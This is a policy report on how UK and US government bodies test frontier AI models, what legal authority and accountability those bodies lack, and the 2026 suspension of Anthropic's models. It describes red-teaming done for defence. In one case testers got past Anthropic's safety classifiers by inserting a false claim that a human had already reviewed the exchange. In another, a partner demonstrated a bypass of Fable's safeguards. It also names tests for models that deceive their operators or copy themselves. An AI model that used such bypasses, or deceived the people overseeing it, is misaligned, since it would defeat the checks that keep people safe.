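# Government capacity to test AI systems and its relation to regulatory oversight

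## What it means for a government to test AI, and what oversight adds

Governments test AI models to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and whether the developer's precautions would stop them. Until 2023, nearly all testing of this kind took place inside the companies that built the models. Since then, the United Kingdom, the United States and a growing number of other countries have set up public bodies to do it. These bodies concentrate on frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time.

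*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its testing body, argues for public testing on the grounds that developers' own safety research followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify its results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the body, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Some tests may also need secret information that only a government holds, such as those that check whether a model's advice on a weapon is sound.

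Testing gives a government knowledge about an AI model. What officials can then do about the model depends on their legal powers, and how well they use those powers depends partly on who can hold them to account. Countries have developed testing capacity, legal powers and accountability at different times and to different extents.

### What happens in a test

The developer supplies the model, and in the UK and the US it does so under a voluntary agreement. The British tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American tester is CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI's agreements cover tests both before and after a model's release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's statement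 *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Testers usually want versions of a model with and without the developer's safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. They test without safeguards to measure what the model can do, since a refusal to answer a question about a pathogen doesn't show whether the model could have answered it. They also test with safeguards on to measure how hard they are to get past. NIST confirms that developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both governments versions that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents and live scores from its classifiers, the filters that flag forbidden exchanges. OpenAI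 gave AISI model variants without certain guardrails, and prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public.

The depth of a tester's access to a model matters. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sends queries and sees only the replies, from white-box access, which includes the model's weights (its trained parameters), architecture, training data and development records. Grey-box access lies between the two and gives the tester some of the model's internal signals. The study received financial support from Google and deals with private evaluators, but its terms apply equally well to public ones.

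As to what testers measure, the UK government set out four areas in 2023:

- abilities that could serve an attacker, for instance in cybercrime, biology or chemistry;
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias;
- the strength of safeguards and of the security around the model;
- loss of human control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to intervene.

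CAISI's 2026 agreements have a narrower focus, on national security.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published in its first year, describes four testing methods that range from cheap to expensive. Automated tests give the model large sets of questions and tasks, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a multi-step task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find an item hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get harmful help from the model. Uplift studies, the slowest method, measure how much the model improves people's performance on a task by comparing people who use it with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests produce scores quickly, but the scores are a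 poor guide to how people use a model in practice. Uplift studies are a much better guide, but they are too laborious to repeat for every danger and every model.

AISI planned its work in tiers. An automated sweep takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the sweep finds something worrying or surprising, manual work follows for another week or two. A large jump in ability calls for full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several more weeks. AISI presented this as an ideal it was still working towards. Even on this schedule, testing a model that requires every tier would take a month or longer.

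The findings go first to the developer, who can act on them immediately. Government testers found that they could get past Anthropic's classifiers by inserting a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange. Anthropic fixed this vulnerability, and a more elaborate attack led it to rebuild the architecture of its safeguards. The findings then go to other parts of government. CAISI convenes national security specialists from several agencies, who give regular feedback. The AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise describes its work as informing governments and helping developers. The public sees less of the findings, but sometimes sees them quickly. The Star reported that AISI published its own findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it in April 2026 without releasing it to the public.

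A favourable test result does not certify that a system is safe. AISI's founding paper ruled out labelling any system "safe" and gave the institute no responsibility for release decisions. AISI later added that the science was too young to support confident assurances, because testers may fail to draw out an ability that a determined user would find.

### What testing capacity consists of

In this report, testing capacity means money, staff, computing power, access to models and time to test them before release. Plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another.

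*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the American institute's at $10 million for 2024 and 2025. The American institute had about a dozen staff at the time. Both countries still recruited well-known researchers, among them Paul Christiano in the US, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving in the UK. Computing power limits how often testers can run a model through long tasks and whether they can give it extra training to reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss.

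A finance ministry can pay for all of that, but it cannot buy access and time in the same way, because the developer decides which versions to hand over and when to release the model. A well-funded tester may receive a version with heavy safeguards only a few days before launch, and then it cannot use most of its expertise. Under a voluntary agreement, the tester has access and time only while the developer is willing to provide them, and only a legal power can change that.

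### Legal authority and accountability

One thing oversight adds to testing is the legal authority to compel access to a model, require changes to it, or delay or stop its release. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores an oversight body's mandate separately from its funding, staff and expertise. This is the right approach, since a body can have a strong mandate but little capacity, or the reverse.

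The other is accountability, which means that testers and the officials who act on tests must answer for their work through publication and before legislatures, auditors and courts. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes a fuller definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. It has three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct (information), a competent body can require a justification of it (debate), and that body can impose consequences if the conduct falls short (judgment). Rost uses these conditions to assess whole arrangements for governing AI, but they apply just as well to a public tester. Publishing a report on a model satisfies the first condition at most. The second needs a committee or a court that can ask why the testers chose those tests, or why a minister held back one model and let another through. The third needs someone who can overturn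 the decision.

Authority and accountability can exist separately. An official may be able to block a release without having to give reasons, while a tester that publishes all its results may have no power to block one.

### Why they grow at different speeds

Governments can build testing capacity quickly because few people need to consent to it. A minister or an agency head can act with existing powers and an existing budget. About eight months after its predecessor began work, the UK AI Safety Institute had hired 23 technical researchers and started testing models before release. By February 2024 it also had 22 partner organisations. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, nine months after it was announced.

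Legislation is slow compared with the pace at which new AI models arrive. The European Union began designing its AI law in 2021 and enacted it in 2024, and its duties phase in over a further three years, according to Araujo and colleagues. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025, more than one a month. At that rate, AISI would assess about 45 models while a legislature spent three years on a bill.

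Divided powers add to the delay. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) read 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. They found that governments often put authority, enforcement and remedy in separate documents, with different dates and different legal force. In North Carolina, rules that let the state see which AI systems it runs had taken effect, while AI-specific means for a person to challenge a decision were still only advisory. They call this "visibility-first governance" and trace it partly to divided authority and limited capacity. They studied only one state closely, and looked at its own use of AI rather than at frontier models. But a government testing frontier models can easily follow the same sequence, gaining the ability to examine them before it has the power to act on what it finds.

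In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

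The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group from Chinese research institutions, graded 24 countries on public evidence and found institutions and rules to be the most developed area. More than half of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for laws, policies and ethical rules, while fewer than 40 percent had them for red teaming and safety audits. The apparent conflict with Schwab and colleagues' finding arises because the World Internet Conference's category includes policies and ethical principles as well as statutes, whereas Schwab and colleagues asked whether a provision is binding. A country can have an AI strategy, a coordinating committee and a code of ethics without having a laboratory able to test a frontier model or a law that applies to the company that made it.

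Four mismatches can follow when capacity, authority and accountability grow at different rates:

- Capacity without authority: skilled testers examine a model but cannot compel access to it or make anything follow from what they find.
- Authority without capacity: the law lets officials demand information or changes, but they have too few people able to judge what to demand.
- Action without a published test: officials restrict a model without publishing a test result, or a threshold fixed in advance, that would explain the decision.
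- Testing without accountability: a public body's findings influence what companies and ministers do, while nobody outside can examine how it reached them.

### Bletchley and the first institutes

The first of these mismatches was deliberate. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The session on testing brought together the leaders of ten countries and the European Union with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what they agreed, calls for testing models before and after deployment, and records that governments planned to invest in public testing "depending on their circumstances". In the UK government's account, the companies would no longer be solely responsible for judging the safety of frontier models, but the statement placed no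 legal duty on them.

The summit quickly led to new institutions. The UK turned a taskforce it had announced in April 2023 into the AI Safety Institute, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counted both among the summit's major tangible results. Japan followed in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* related the new bodies to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control while it is new, when nobody yet knows what it will do. An institute that gathers evidence early can help ease this problem.

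Araujo and colleagues gave an early academic description of the design in October 2024. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Testing was their main activity, and their research, standards work and international cooperation grew out of it. Only the British institute had published substantial work on specific tests. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on its partners' work.

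Araujo and colleagues saw practical reasons for not giving an institute regulatory powers. A small expert body could hire sought-after researchers and keep up with a field that changes far faster than most areas of policy. Without enforcement duties, it avoided the procedures that come with them and the political fights around such an economically important industry. They thought that in most jurisdictions an institute would probably do better not to regulate. They treated the EU's AI Office, which enforces the Union's AI law, as an exception that followed from that law.

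They also recorded the institutes' weaknesses. The institutes needed timely access from companies that might find the scrutiny burdensome, and the British institute denied press reports that some developers had failed to cooperate. Working so closely with industry could also affect the testers' impartiality. But being part of government gave the institutes some leverage, since a company that refused to cooperate might bring stricter rules on itself. The strength of that leverage depends on how likely the company thinks stricter rules are.

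The argument for light procedure also has a limit. Araujo and colleagues noted that elaborate procedures matter most where an agency hands out money or makes appointments, because fairness and transparency are then paramount. A body that only tests and reports can do without many of these procedures. Once officials begin to hold back models based on its reports, by the same reasoning it needs the procedures that the first institutes were built to avoid.

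## The US testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The American institute initially had some legal backing. On 30 October 2023, two days before Kamala Harris announced the institute, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report the results of their own safety tests to the Commerce Department. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The institute has continued under new names, but it now needs developers' consent to see an unreleased model.

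### The reporting duty and its repeal

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. The duty applied to any company training, or intending to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The company had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training, how it protected the work, who held the model's weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

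This power was narrow. A company had to report on its tests but did not have to give the government the model, and the order did not let Commerce delay a release because of a report's contents. Still, the duty applied to every developer above the limit, including any that preferred not to cooperate, and the reports gave officials something to compare with their own testers' results. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

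The institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued after the order ended because they were voluntary. The centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign agreements until May 2026. So for more than fifteen months, these three large developers had no federal duty to report their tests and no announced agreement to let the government run its own.

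### New names and new tasks

In its first year the institute also worked with other governments. In November 2024 it founded an international network of testing bodies. The network has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. Around the same time, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a model before its release.

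In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. The centre kept testing, but focused more on security and foreign competitors. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recalls that people had expected it to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the centre to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Two months later the centre published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

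The centre's small staff also has to do work other than testing. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a paper on the statistics of model evaluations, a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and an arrangement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to evaluate AI products that federal agencies may buy.

In autumn 2026 the centre took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change very probably resulted from Trump's order that the executive branch say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. By 30 September, NIST had also changed its main web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), to use the new term.

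### What the agreements give and what they lack

The agreements of May 2026 give CAISI access to models before and after release, often with the safeguards weakened or removed. They also allow tests in classified environments, which matters when the test questions or the right answers are secret. Staff from other agencies can take part. In return, developers get feedback on their models and a single office to deal with, since Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's main federal contact for AI testing.

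Developers do not have to act on the test results. NIST said the agreements would support "voluntary product improvements", and it announced no minimum testing period and no rule about which models a company must submit. A developer could therefore provide a model late, read the findings and release the model unchanged without breaking any announced term.

Officials are also free to ignore the results. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre's experts. It reports that CAISI had only a marginal part in the decisions that summer to restrict models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline.

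It is hard to tell how much the tests change the models. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This reflects poorly on CAISI, but it may have found vulnerabilities that weren't listed, because developers decide what these documents include and some of CAISI's work is classified. Anthropic's 2025 account jointly credited American and British testers with finding attacks that led it to repair its classifiers. It seems fairer to conclude that the public can see the British institute's effect on these models but not CAISI's.

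The agreements may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. In 2024 a company that refused to cooperate risked stricter rules later. Since the administration's intervention in June 2026, such a company has had reason to fear that officials will restrict its next model. That probably makes companies more willing to give CAISI access, but the pressure comes from officials outside the centre, who can apply it regardless of what the testers find.

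### Money, staff and workload

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies update their technology. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding half of the loan to the appropriation.

Published comparisons with the United Kingdom differ because only some count the loan. Transformer, which includes it, says that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, counts only the $10 million appropriation and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million, and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so both comparisons imply a British budget of between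 $80 million and $90 million a year.

The larger figure better reflects what CAISI can spend in 2026, but the smaller one is a safer basis for long-term planning. The loan covers only two years, and a testing body needs to offer specialists longer employment than that. Bills before Congress would raise the appropriation, but unless one passes, the centre's funding will return to $10 million when the loan runs out.

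The American institute had about a dozen staff in 2024. By July 2026 the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer, which also reports that many people rate CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers the government recruited at the start, was still CAISI's head of AI safety.

With this budget, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If it did all of them after signing its first agreements in August 2024, it completed about two a month. That is a respectable rate for a body of its size, but NIST did not say what it counts as an evaluation. A few days of automated testing and a month of red teaming by specialists might each count as one, so the total is weak evidence of how closely CAISI examined any particular model.

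OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, called for a stronger CAISI in early June 2026 and asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI has its own interest in this, since a well-staffed federal office with no power to block a release is convenient for a developer. But its request is also evidence that the companies don't regard the tests as a great burden.

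### Three heads in four months

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House removed the first, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Chris Fall took over and announced the May agreements, then resigned in July after about three months in the job. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting director of CAISI.

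In July, a nomination for a permanent director was reportedly several weeks away, but Raman was still acting director in November. He also runs the rest of NIST, a large agency with laboratories in many fields besides AI. ABC News reports that other staff have left but does not say how many.

Burns's removal also makes it harder for CAISI to recruit qualified people. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to test them learned to do so at a frontier developer, and CAISI hires from this small group. Christiano, for example, had earlier led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. If a past job at a company the president dislikes can end an appointment within a week, some qualified people will not apply. A government could reasonably worry that a former employee will go easy on an old employer, but recusal rules can deal with that.

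The centre's public record also became less stable. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on a web page that described what the companies had agreed to. By 11 May the page was gone. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. Spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and the reason for the removal remained unclear. It does not seem to have affected the testing, since Transformer's sources said two months later that testing continued as before.

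### Closer to the White House

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but White House officials have had a growing say in its work. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage it jointly with him. Reuters reported this in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a 12 October report by the news site The Information. According to that report, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

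Four weeks later, ABC News carried an Associated Press report of an informal arrangement. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. The two accounts are broadly consistent, but both rely on unnamed sources, and neither makes clear whether the three officials have moved or who now approves the centre's findings.

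There is a good case for the change. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The events of the summer support this view. The officials who decided what to do about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models mostly worked in the White House and the Treasury, and the people who had tested frontier models for two years had little influence on them. Testers who work near the decision-makers can correct a mistake before it becomes policy. Supporters of the arrangement also told the Associated Press that it could raise the centre's standing and perhaps its budget.

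Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and might alter or mute results to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out policy for the public. None of the critics cited a finding that the White House had changed. But Cairncross, who would now supervise the people who write CAISI's model reports, was one of the officials who told it in June to stop publishing them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

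Much of the trouble comes from the informal reporting line. If Congress moved CAISI by statute, it could name the official in charge, provide a budget and specify what the centre must publish. The current arrangement settles none of this. It also makes responsibility harder to trace, because when a report fails to appear, Lutnick can point to the White House, which can reply that CAISI belongs to Commerce.

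### What the June halt stopped

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary, the pause was to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. The order, which Trump had signed a week earlier, assigned other parts of government to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Some officials complained that a new group would do work CAISI already did. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

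Later accounts describe the halt more broadly. In November ABC News carried the Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This is too sweeping. NIST's list includes five items from after the halt:

| Publication | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | An open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| Assessment of Kimi K3, with the British institute | July 2026 | Cyber abilities of a Chinese open-weight model |
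| Assessment of GLM-5.3 | After the model's release on 14 August 2026 | Z.ai's next model |
| Practices for incident readiness and response | After the autumn change of name | Incidents during the training and testing of models |
| Draft guidance on evaluating uplift | Open for comment until 22 February 2027 | How to measure what a model adds to a person's abilities |

The two guidance documents may have come out after the Associated Press story. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had been public for months by then.

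CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and its cyber abilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. NIST (2026) added that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, but cautioned that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards. These findings could help a company choose a model or a legislator judge how far China was behind. Before the halt, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

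So any complete halt on model reports lasted less than six weeks. But Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, complained in August that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan. The summary of the GLM-5.2 report is consistent with his complaint, since it covers the model's capabilities, safeguards and security but not propaganda or censorship.

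The public record also lacks recent reports on American models. NIST's list has reports on three Chinese models from after the halt and none on an American one, even though CAISI was testing American models throughout. The June instruction cannot fully explain this. The last listed report on an American model came from the joint test with the British institute in late 2024, and all later model reports concern Chinese systems, with American models included only for comparison. Even before the pause, more than 40 evaluations had produced only a handful of public reports, so the public had never seen most of what CAISI learned.

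CAISI has sound reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help an attacker, and developers that share unreleased models expect CAISI to protect their trade secrets. But security alone can't explain the pattern. For Kimi K3, NIST published a breakdown of how many tasks the model completed at each stage of developing an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). If that is safe to publish about a model anyone can download, it is hard to argue that a similar breakdown for an American model already on sale would be too dangerous. Commercial confidentiality and the terms of the voluntary agreements are more likely explanations. CAISI doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model, and it has no Chinese partner whose cooperation it could lose.

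The Associated Press story compares this with how the government tests cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, analyses the data, publishes it and sets national standards. CAISI does the equivalent testing and analysis for American models, but it publishes little of what it finds and cannot set binding standards.

The administration has not explained the June instruction in detail. Neither the White House nor CAISI immediately answered Gizmodo's questions in June. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Wall Street Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. It is therefore unclear whether officials lifted the pause in July, made an exception for Chinese models, or had always meant it to cover only American models.

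### Two letters from Congress

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's aims and praised the expertise of the National Security Agency, which has a leading role under the new order. In favour of publication, he argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's results and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the two officials to let the centre continue its work alongside the other agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

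Khanna's letter was more hostile. He is the senior Democrat on the House select committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published the letter, which he sent to Lutnick on 13 August. He gave Lutnick until 1 September to answer four questions:

- why Burns and Fall had left, why the details of the testing agreements had disappeared from the website, and why CAISI could not publish its model assessments;
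- how the department would respond to the security problems that testers had found in Kimi K3;
- how it would measure and reduce the risks from Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director;
- whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

Khanna's letter is inconsistent about how Fall left. Khanna writes at the start that Fall resigned, but his first question refers to reports that the White House had ousted both men. The Associated Press also reports that Fall resigned, so that is the safer version.

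Neither letter had legal force. Budd wrote as an individual senator. Khanna wrote as the ranking member, the leader of the minority party on his committee, who cannot issue a subpoena alone. In the terms Rost takes from Mark Bovens, both men asked the administration to justify its conduct, but neither could impose a consequence if it declined.

Budd got part of what he wanted, though his letter may not have been the reason. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks after he wrote, and more reports on Chinese models followed. Khanna's question about the halt was still open in November, when the Associated Press sent the White House its own questions about the centre. The White House did not respond to the specific questions. It sent a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, and about a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned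 from his science advisers.

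## The 2026 executive order and the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

In June 2026 the Trump administration started a second programme for testing frontier models, separate from CAISI's agreements. The programme is voluntary and relies on a classified test. Ten days after announcing it, the administration used export-control law, which is compulsory and requires no test, to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back its next models, and OpenAI agreed.

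The new policy began with Anthropic's April decision to limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. The decision caused alarm in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony because he feared the order could weaken America's lead in AI. According to The Next Web, that draft would have imposed a mandatory 90-day review before release. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, asks developers for a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

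### What section 3 of the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, put three departments in charge of the programme: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency. It gave them 60 days to set up the programme and required them to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. CAISI, which is part of NIST and has more experience of testing frontier models than any other federal body, therefore had only a consultative role.

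The departments' first task was to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting several officials, but it is unclear whether that means setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both. This part of the order does not mention NIST. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its own model scored.

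The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. Being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model count as covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model and that the programme has to run on existing appropriations.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Under the order, the period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does, although press reports often describe it as a review before public release.

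Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still meet the terms, but the British institute's full set of tests takes a month or more. The possible gaps in the programme listed by the Congressional Research Service include reviews too short to identify the risks, developers that decline to take part, and criteria that cover too few models.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals, use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the model. Early access to a leading model is also commercially valuable. The order does not specify criteria for choosing partners or who decides if the developer and the government disagree.

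Two clauses limit the order's legal effect. Section 3(c) states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export-control law without breaching the order. Section 5(c) states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Executive orders routinely include such a clause, but it matters more here because the order provides no appeal. If officials kept a model for longer than 30 days, the developer could not sue for breach of the order, although other laws might offer a remedy.

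The order does not specify what should happen if a model does badly in the review. A model that passes the threshold becomes eligible for a voluntary process. Whatever the model's score, the developer does not have to delay its release, and the government gains no power to stop it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with several layers of safeguards, as the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* explains. In a letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models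 for everyone.

The *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court brief from Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued over the new framework, says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The brief cites a complaint that the company Legion LegalTech filed against the United States on 23 June.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what made the letter necessary. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method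 was narrow and had revealed a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

An unnamed official gave Axios a different reason, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could meet the condition Sacks described by repairing the safeguards, and a test of Fable could check the repair, but it could not show whether the government's systems were ready.

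Commerce restored access in stages, starting with Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners that the government did not name. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that both models were available again on 1 July. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. Neither the government nor Anthropic has published a test showing what had changed.

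The suspension also affected people who were using the models for defence. Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The suspension may still have been worthwhile if the models were as dangerous as Sacks said, but the public has no way of checking whether they were.

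### Why Commerce needed no threshold and no hearing

The administration has not published the legal basis for the letter. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once advised the Justice Department on national security, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. On his reading, the mechanism has three parts.

The regulations cover physical goods and "technology", which includes information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is why the letter applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular export with immediate effect. BIS had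 earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

An "is informed" letter applies to one company and its products, so BIS doesn't have to publish a general threshold that would also cover a competitor's model with the same abilities. It also doesn't have to invite public comment, as an agency normally must before it makes a rule. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that BIS has exceeded its powers, but it has no ordinary right to a hearing before the restriction begins.

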